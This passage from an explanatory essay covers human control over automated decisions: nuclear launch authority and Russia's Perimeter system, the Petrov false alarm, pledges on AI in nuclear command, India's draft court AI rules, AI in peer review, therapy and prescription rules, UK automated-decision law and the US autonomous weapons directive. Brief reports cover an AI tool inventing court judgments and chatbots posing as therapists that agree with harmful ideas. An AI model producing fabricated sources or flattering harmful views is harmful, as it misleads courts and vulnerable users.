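Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions giving advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies would find out and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. For two decades, most people who might have objected did not know about the arrangement. Scholars mentioned it in print in the early 1980s, but documentary proof came only with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

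Delegating launch authority in advance weakened the president's control but left the decision with people. A general who had lost contact with Washington could still doubt what his instruments showed.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could order a reply. Engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s to get the order through anyway. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff, the top military command, first switches the system on during a crisis by sending part of the unlocking code to a radio bunker. If sensors there detect nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff, the equipment forms a launch order and sends it to special rockets. These fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting signals that fire the missiles below. In a test on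 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched.

Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker did. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators, wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. A Pentagon contractor interviewed other former officials for a study that Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published with *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them. Several others said it had deployed them but would activate them only in a crisis.

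*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws on Soviet documents as well as memoirs. These sources suggest that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which Moscow would announce to its enemy when switching it on, but that the idea had too little support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Podvig's account of this seems better supported than the rival recollections, but he adds that outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers in the bunker had.

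The officers' freedom to refuse matters more than whether the bunker was staffed. Officers who had lost contact with Moscow, and whose sensors were registering nuclear explosions, would have had little basis for refusing and no one to ask, so their approval might have been nominal. But Perimeter made it less urgent to launch on warning alone, because leaders who trusted it could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

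### Making it safe to wait

In the 1960s, Soviet military leaders believed that a surprise attack would leave them almost unable to retaliate, so they sought the means to strike first. Burr and Savranskaya describe how political leaders, as they came to understand the effects of nuclear war, insisted on stronger missile silos and better command systems so that they could retaliate rather than strike first. A government commission recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating.

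Geography was one reason for this choice. The Soviet Union had no radars near the United States, so it would have seen incoming missiles later than the Americans would have seen Soviet ones. The shorter warning time would have made launching on warning extremely risky, so the Soviet Union made its retaliation depend less on warning.

An invented example shows how this reduces the value of a fast reply. Suppose starting a nuclear war by mistake does 100 units of harm, and being unable to answer a real attack also does 100. If a government that waits has a chance *r* of still being able to reply, an instant reply to a real attack avoids an expected 100 × (1 − *r*) units of harm, while an instant reply to a false alarm causes 100. If the alarm has a probability *p* of being real, launching at once is better than waiting only when *p* × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must exceed 1/(2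 − *r*).

| What the government has | Chance of replying after waiting (*r*) | Gain from an instant reply to a real attack | How sure it must be that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed missiles and one command post | 10% | 90 | 53% |
| Submarines and hardened silos, but still one command post | 40% | 60 | 63% |
| The same forces and several backup command posts | 95% | 5 | 95% |

Submarines help because an attacker cannot easily find them. Soviet geography made them harder to deploy, so Moscow relied more on land-based missiles, some of them on mobile launchers. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. As the second row shows, surviving missiles are of limited use if no order can reach them. Backup command posts and spare communication channels,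 including Perimeter's rockets, provided other ways to send the order.

The example makes speed look better than it should, because a mistaken nuclear war is probably far worse than a failure to retaliate. Retaliation is useful mostly as a threat that deters an attack, and carrying it out does little good once deterrence has failed.

Locks that require a code add a step to a launch, so by themselves they slow retaliation and make it more important that whoever holds the code survives. But they let a government disperse its weapons, which makes them harder to destroy, without giving every crew the power to start a war. The government can also release the codes late in a crisis instead of delegating launch authority years before.

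The Soviet Union built a similar barrier into its launch procedure. In peacetime its equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the top leaders would confer by telephone and could send a preliminary command that made launching possible. They would then wait for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to launch. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Even so, Blair wrote in 1993 that both countries' armed forces held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so the locks restrained missile crews more than the high command.

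These measures reduced the pressure but did not end it. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects this may be partly meant to keep enemies guessing.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

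On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. An inquiry reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

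Petrov used knowledge that the software lacked. He thought that an attack without warning was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that false alarms happened. Developers could have programmed the computer to disregard small attacks, but only if they had anticipated this situation.

Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and the alarm had apparently already reached the General Staff automatically. There is no sign that anyone there was preparing to act on it, and at that stage they could have done no more than send the preliminary command. Others would probably have recognised the error without him.

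One officer's good judgment is also too little evidence to estimate how often people get such decisions right. No real attack has come, so the record contains only false alarms and can't show whether the same officers would have dismissed a warning of a real attack. The record is also incomplete, and if a false alarm had ever led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to document it.

Less famous incidents add some evidence. In January 1978 a Soviet radar commander ran a training programme without telling his superiors, and it sent every higher command centre an alarm showing missiles on their way from China. Another command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised the mistake and did not obey. This second incident is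 better evidence for human judgment than Petrov's case because it involved more people, although going on alert is a much smaller step than launching.

Soviet officers were sceptical of alarms partly because their equipment was unreliable. A better warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but its operators would have less reason to doubt the ones that remained.

### Promises of human control

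Most governments that have publicly committed to a human role in nuclear launch decisions did so only after AI became a concern. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of these commitments, which differs in important ways.

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
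| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions, which must require "positive human actions" |
| US report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, "in all cases" |
| Russia's report on the same treaty, 2026 | Human judgment must play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

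The 2022 commitment is stronger than the one between the United States and China because the word "informing" extends it to what happens before a decision reaches the president. A president who approved a strike in three minutes, knowing only what a machine had told him, would satisfy the US–China wording but might not satisfy the 2022 wording. The American statute is also weaker than it looks, because it says only that AI efforts "should not compromise" the principle.

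The nuclear powers have resisted having other countries set the rules on AI in nuclear command. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards global governance of the technology, so a vote against the nuclear resolution is not evidence of a plan to automate nuclear command. According to the news site InDepthNews, negotiators at the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation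 Treaty removed the draft's language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts.

In November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents reached a broader understanding about military AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries still lack agreed definitions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human involvement into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is entering nuclear weapons systems before those safeguards exist.

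### The argument for a faster reply

Some strategists want more automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version of Perimeter, popularly called the "dead hand", to deter an attack on Washington (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). They reason that if faster or stealthier missiles leave a president too little time to decide, an enemy may hope to strike before he can, and that an automatic response would remove this hope. Automating the response would also remove human hesitation. One Soviet general recalled that in a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to press a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

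Brezhnev's hesitation is also a reason for keeping people in the decision. Speed is valuable only if an attack could destroy the ability to reply later. In the last row of the first table, automation can add at most five percentage points to the chance of a reply, while exposing the country to false alarms for as long as it is switched on. If new sensors made submarines easier to find, or a cyberattack could cut off the command posts, the chance of replying without automation would fall and the pressure to automate would return. Adding backup command posts or giving named officers authority in advance would then be safer than automation, though Eisenhower's instructions show that delegation also carries risks.

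A more modest proposal would use AI only to improve warning. American systems already detect and track launches with semi-automated technology, and Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Faster checking could give a leader more time to think. But Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. The leader would then have more to read without any extra time to read it.

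Apart from any concern about warning time, governments may also want automation to make their nuclear threats more credible. A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to make credible because carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of retaliation would not stop a machine. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the public, who read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned other countries not to help. Each of the three experiments gave some evidence that automating a nuclear threat made it more credible or made people more willing to give in, although the results were not consistent. Automation also had a drawback for the country making the threat, since members of the public who read an automated threat were more willing to raise military spending than those who read a vague one.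 Survey answers may not predict what a cabinet would do in a crisis, and the paper does not recommend that any country adopt such systems.

A government might still be tempted to automate its nuclear forces to frighten a neighbour, even if submarines and backup command posts made those forces perfectly safe from attack. The threat would work only if the system were public, so the government would have to openly break its promise of human control.

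## Current limits on AI in courts, peer review and health care

Courts, scientific conferences and clinics can usually take longer over a decision than a government that thinks missiles are on their way. But delays hurt the people who are waiting, and when enough people are waiting, someone proposes using AI to help. Several institutions have recently set limits on how it can be used.

### India's draft court rules

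India's courts had 53.9 million pending cases at the end of 2025 (Moneylife, *Court Case Pendency Rises to 5.39 Crore*, 2026; a crore is ten million). In July 2026, the law minister told parliament that the number was 56.4 million (Telangana Today, *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts*, 2026). By mid-November, it was more than 58 million (Mohanty, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, 2026). The backlog grew by roughly 13,000 cases a day over those ten and a half months. Most of it is in the district and subordinate courts, which had 49.8 million cases in July (Bar and Bench, *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, 2026).

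Part of the problem is a shortage of judges. Mohanty reports that nearly a quarter of judges' posts in the high courts and district courts are vacant. S. R. Singh, a retired high court judge, blamed the appointment process, which starts only after a judge retires and can take up to three years, even though retirement dates are known well in advance. Filling every vacancy would give India about a third more judges without any change to the rules on AI.

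On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India's AI committee published a draft of the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. The draft's central rule is that no judicial outcome "shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". It also forbids courts to use AI to score people for bail or flight risk, judge whether a witness is credible, or predict how anyone in a case will behave. It bans AI that nobody can explain from any process that could materially affect someone's rights or liberty.

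With written approval and human supervision, courts could still use AI for many tasks, including checking new filings for defects, scheduling hearings, transcribing and translating, finding precedents, summarising documents and deciding which cases should come first. The order of cases is not a judicial outcome, but in a court with a ten-year queue it can determine whether someone gets a hearing while the result still matters to them.

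The draft protects its bans much better than its other safeguards.

| Rule in the draft | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| No outcome by algorithm alone, no risk scoring | Nobody |
| Take reasonable care to check AI output before using it | The officer responsible for using the tool, with written reasons |
| Assess a tool's risks before approving it | The chief justice, with written reasons, if the general principles still hold |
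| Use AI only for the listed purposes | The approving authority, with written reasons |

The second row describes the most likely route to nominal approval. A judge with hundreds of files may use an AI summary of the evidence, record a reason for not checking it and sign the order, so a human has formally decided the case. The draft makes that judge fully accountable for the result but sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a judge may decide in a day.

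Officials would also have to give written reasons for refusing a tool, because the draft creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. But every high court would have to maintain manual or other fallback methods for essential work, and test them periodically, in case an AI system failed. YouTube could restore human review in 2020 because it still had its reviewers, and a court that regularly practised its manual methods would likewise find it easier to switch a tool off.

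None of this appears to be in force yet. The committee extended the comment deadline to 15 July, and that month the association of lawyers who file cases at the Supreme Court urged caution about deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November. Adoption could also be uneven, because the Chief Justice of India would bring the rules into force only for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each of the 25 high courts would choose a date for that court and the ones below it.

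India's high courts have set different policies on AI. Kerala's requires its district courts to use an AI tool to transcribe witness testimony, while Gujarat's has adopted a much more cautious policy, according to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*. Jagran reports that many judges also use AI for research and for dictating orders.

At least one judge has relied too much on AI. In August 2025 a junior civil judge in the state of Andhra Pradesh issued an order in a property dispute that cited four judgments that did not exist. The judge later admitted to using an AI tool for the first time to draft an order, according to the legal news site ApniLaw. In February 2026 the Supreme Court said that relying on fake judgments may be misconduct and not just an error of law (LiveLaw, *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*,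 2026). A month later the same two Supreme Court judges called the spread of such judgments a worldwide problem of epidemic proportions, according to the blog Law and Other Things (2026). At a later hearing they made clear that they were not trying to stop the use of AI (Shrivastava, 2026).

The draft's central ban probably would not have covered this order, since a human judge signed it and presumably agreed with it. The duty to check AI output does apply, but it is the provision an officer can waive. Invented precedents are among the easiest AI errors to find, because the losing side has a strong reason to look them up. A summary that leaves out awkward testimony would be much harder to spot.

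### Peer review

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before a journal or conference decides whether to accept them. Computer science relies heavily on conferences, which can't let papers wait for review because their dates are fixed. When submissions multiply, the organisers have to find more reviewers or settle for quicker reviews.

Submissions to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose from about 7,300 for 2024 to about 19,500 for 2026. The AAAI conference, which covers all of artificial intelligence, received nearly 29,000 for 2026, more than twice as many as the year before. Many conferences now require authors to review other people's papers, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of submissions, but this brings in reviewers who are inexperienced or reluctant.

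Some reviewers use AI to write their reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2024 that a language model had written or substantially altered about 11 per cent of the text in that year's ICLR reviews. Their method estimates the share across thousands of reviews and does not identify which reviewers used AI. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, as one would expect if people turn to AI when short of time. People who leave reviews to the last minute may also be less conscientious in general, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

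Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and classed 21 per cent, or nearly 16,000, as entirely AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use. The company benefits if the problem looks large, but even if its software had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human-written reviews, that would account for only about 750 of the nearly 16,000. The 11 per cent figure is a share of text and the 21 per cent figure is a share of whole reviews, so comparing them does not show how fast the practice grew.

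ICLR's 2026 policy allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted. A reviewer who read the paper, formed a view and had a model write it up could comply. Someone who pasted in the paper and submitted the output would find it hard to claim meaningful responsibility for the judgment. The two reviews may look much the same, so evidence that a model wrote a review does not establish that the reviewer broke the policy.

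In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer one of two policies on using language models in reviewing. The strict policy prohibited any use. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own wording, provided the paper stayed confidential, but they could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review. The organisers asked reviewers which policy they preferred and did not impose the strict policy on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one.

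In March 2026 the organisers announced that they had found 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, in which reviewers under the strict policy had used a language model. The 506 reviewers responsible had agreed to the rule. Because most were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, the conference rejected 497 of the papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of submissions, without considering their merits. People checked each flagged review before the conference punished anyone.

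This is among the firmest enforcement of any limit on AI so far. Reviewers who saved an afternoon's work lost a paper that may have taken months, a far heavier penalty than the woollen clothiers ever faced for using a gig mill. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong were also penalized. The count of violations is a minimum, since the check could detect only some kinds of use and covered only people under the strict policy. It doesn't show how many of the other reviewers asked a model for its opinion of the paper.

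Offering two policies may have made ICML's strict one easier to enforce. Reviewers who felt unable to work without AI had the permissive policy as an alternative, so it was hard for them to argue that they had to break the strict one. But the permissive policy also has a weakness, because the organisers cannot see what a reviewer asked a model in private.

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave every paper that went to full review in the main track one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject, and people made the decisions. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. At three hours per review, the same work would take people about 69,000 hours.

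In a survey afterwards, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions on how to improve the research. This makes it harder to defend the ban on quality alone. The ratings don't prove that the AI reviews were more accurate, and authors may simply like detailed comments from a reviewer who cannot reject their paper. But a chair with 30,000 submissions and too few willing reviewers will find the result hard to ignore. Barring the AI from giving scores formally leaves the decision to humans, though whether it does so in practice depends on how many tired reviewers read the AI's comments before settling on their own score.

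The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's medical research, has a stricter, older rule. Since June 2023 it has forbidden its reviewers to use generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them. Its main reason is confidentiality, because a reviewer who uploads an application to an outside service no longer controls where the text goes. Running a model on the agency's own computers would largely remove that objection, so the ban would then need another justification, such as the value of expert judgment. Members of Parliament similarly lost interest in the ban on gig mills in the English cloth trade once they believed the machine's work was as good as a person's.

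The NIH has also tried cutting demand. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, and it does not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own work. The agency had found that some researchers submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Few researchers came close to six a year, so the cap probably removed little of the existing load. But a tool that drafts an application in an hour lets a researcher produce the fortieth with almost as little effort as the first, and the cap is useful because it stops AI from creating a much larger load this way.

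Without a count like ICML's, it is hard to tell how well NIH reviewers obey the ban. In a 2025 survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, more than half said they had used AI when reviewing papers, which gives some reason to doubt compliance. Grant reviewers may comply more often because their confidentiality rules are tighter than those of most journals.

### Therapy in Illinois

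In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first American states to ban AI therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and that professional may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or communicate with clients therapeutically. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and it may handle scheduling, billing and notes. Using AI to record or transcribe a session requires the client's consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

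The shortage of mental health professionals that puts pressure on the Illinois law began before the law passed. The federal government estimated in 2024 that about 122 million Americans, over a third of the population, lived in areas without enough of these professionals. The law did not provide for training more. Someone who cannot find or afford a therapist may have no permitted alternative.

How much patients lose under the ban depends on how well the forbidden treatment works. In a trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than on the waiting list. But the trial compared Therabot with no treatment, and researchers monitored the conversations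 and could step in. The results don't show how an unsupervised product would do with someone in crisis, when the most serious errors are likely. The American Psychological Association warned federal regulators in early 2025 about chatbots that posed as therapists and tended to agree with harmful ideas.

At least one company, Slingshot AI, complied by blocking people in Illinois from using its therapy chatbot, Ash. The company complained that the law shut out products designed for mental health while leaving general chatbots available. Slingshot has a commercial interest, but its complaint has some merit, because a general-purpose assistant that is not offered as therapy is much harder to bring under the ban, and self-help material is exempt.

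In a national survey in early 2025, about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked generative AI for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The survey predates the Illinois law, so it cannot show the law's effect. It does suggest that even if the law succeeded against every company that advertises chatbot therapy, thousands of people in Illinois could still confide in general chatbots. There was a similar gap in New Orleans, where the police followed the procedure for official searches but also received alerts from someone else's cameras.

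### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which a system from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, the first such arrangement in the country. The state used its regulatory sandbox, which relaxes particular rules for one company while it tests a product. Outside this exemption, a licensed professional must still prescribe.

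The reason was again a shortage. The Association of American Medical Colleges has projected that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036, and Utah has relatively few primary care doctors for its population. Prescription renewals take up a lot of doctors' time, and a patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug for blood pressure or depression.

The pilot can only renew prescriptions, and only for about 190 common drugs. It excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. The system asks the patient questions and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a problem. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could handle that class by itself.

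Checking 250 cases can reveal frequent errors but gives only weak evidence about rare ones. If doctors found no serious mistakes in all 250, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. The company, Doctronic, has reported that its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases rather than renewals.

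Supporters can fairly reply that hurried doctors also renew prescriptions with little review. If so, Utah is replacing nominal approval with a machine that at least runs through the questions every time. The American Medical Association warned that leaving doctors out puts patients at risk. Doctors have a professional interest in staying involved, but they are also the people most likely to know what a renewal form leaves out.

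Both American cases are too recent to judge. The most important harms in Utah, such as a dose that somebody should have lowered months earlier, take time to appear. Success in Illinois depends on whether people without a therapist end up better or worse off, which the number of fines does not measure.

### Britain moves from prohibition to safeguards

The United Kingdom loosened its rule on automated decisions without a particular surge in demand. Its data protection law used to give people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing them a loan. This was the same European rule that the SCHUFA case tested. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026.

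| | Before | Since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented | Permitted on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data |
| Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Prohibited with narrow exceptions | Still prohibited with narrow exceptions |
| Safeguards | A person could ask for human intervention and contest the decision | The organisation must also tell people about the decision and let them respond to it |

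Ministers argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged organisations from automating decisions that a machine could make quickly and safely. They wanted businesses and public services to benefit from automation, and expected the whole Act, which also covers many other matters, to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. They also pointed out that the safeguards remained and that sensitive data kept its stronger protection.

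Another argument for the change is that it encourages honesty. Under the old law, an organisation could escape the prohibition by putting a person at the end of the process, which gave it a reason to hire someone to click "approve". The new law counts a decision as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement. An organisation that admits to automating decisions can now usually do so legally if it offers the safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend that a person made them.

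Critics, including the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, objected that the change shifts the burden to the individual. Someone has to realise that a machine made the decision, suspect that it was wrong and have the time to challenge it. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal its batch denials. If a British lender's software wrongly refused 3,000 people and 5 per cent of them challenged it, even a perfect appeals process would leave 2,850 refusals uncorrected. People with the least money, time or English would probably be less likely to complain.

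Human intervention on request, as a safeguard, can also come under the same pressure as the rule it replaced. It takes staff, and requests will rise with the number of automated decisions. An organisation that automated because it was short of staff may have few people to hear the challenges.

Critics also disliked a power that lets ministers define, through regulations, what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use it to require that reviewers have the time and authority to change the result, which would make it harder to pass off nominal approval as meaningful involvement. During a backlog, a minister could instead decide that a brief look is enough. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, so the change would at least be public.

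Ten months is too short to tell which of them was right. Useful evidence would include how many significant decisions organisations now automate, how many people challenge them and how often a human reverses the result. A low number of challenges could mean that the decisions are good or that people don't know they can object, so somebody would also need to recheck a sample of uncontested decisions.

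## Current limits on AI in weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite this rule without a vote in Congress, whereas British ministers need Parliament's approval to define the equally elastic phrase "meaningful human involvement".

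### What the directive requires

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and that "human judgment" does not mean manual control. News reports often wrongly describe the directive as a ban on these weapons, or as a rule that a person must approve every shot. A commander can exercise human judgment beforehand, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, a commander confident that the only vehicles in a valley were enemy tanks might satisfy the directive by sending in a weapon that chose its own targets there. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation.

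The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Kind of weapon | What the operator does | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target, or a specific group of targets, for the weapon to attack | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as microwaves that stall an engine |

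In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that lawyers have examined it, and that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Every weapon under the directive, reviewed or not, must also pass realistic tests against opponents trying to defeat it.

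The boundary between the first two rows is hard to draw. A semi-autonomous weapon may search, track, prioritise targets and choose when to fire, as long as an operator has selected the target or group. The group can be a particular formation of tanks but not tanks in general. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical case of a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

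The same article says that the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decided whether to strike. On a weapon like this, the human role depends on a procedure and perhaps a software setting, so an army could remove that role without visibly changing the drone. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review for any weapon that has an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one.

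It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, noted that no weapon was known to have gone through the review as of 2019. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required one, or the department had kept its reviews secret.

### Exemptions and the waiver

One exemption is for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, more missiles or drones arrive at once than defenders can deal with individually. Suppose a ship detects 20 missiles 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, so an operator who needs 10 seconds to approve each shot can approve at most ten. More operators could share the work, but a missile first detected at 3 kilometres would arrive in only 10 seconds.

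The directive therefore excuses some defensive weapons from senior review. To qualify, a weapon must have an operator who supervises it and can stop it, and it may attack only equipment ("materiel"), not people. It must also be defending a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, and does not require the incoming attack to be time-critical. Weapons under either exemption must still meet the testing requirements, pass legal review and satisfy the human judgment standard. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding.

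This exemption is better designed than the suspension of the woollen statutes, because its limits were set before any emergency. It has no end date, but a ship's missile defences would lose the exemption if they gradually turned into a weapon that hunts soldiers. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is more likely to expand, since it will apply to more weapons as armed forces deploy more drones and robot boats.

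The waiver is much broader. Any of four senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not confine it to defensive weapons. In a long war, almost anything could count as an urgent need. The main check is a requirement in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 that the department notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days.

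### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which blamed "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the military's adoption of AI. It argued that America's competitors were already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews thereafter.

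The memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI, kept commanders accountable for how they use it, and did not order him to drop the human judgment standard. But it directed agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without identifying them, so its effect depends largely on whether the department considers senior review to be one.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, asked Hegseth how the department would prevent a hurried revision from causing friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an accident in an allied country might lead its government to restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. On this argument, safeguards help the armed forces fight.

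The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to protect the standard from quick revision. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. Under the draft, the phrase would require, among other things, that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The draft would also ban autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

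The Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The House committee's version is weaker because it tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves most of the details to the department. Even the Senate's text would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. With that cut, the office could do fewer rigorous tests even though the law still required them.

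The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The defence bill also seems unfinished. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering additions to the bill on 3 December.

Meanwhile the department has been reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has if the legislation does not come. They plan to nominate a commander by 7 January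 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by October.

### Recording the risk of inaction

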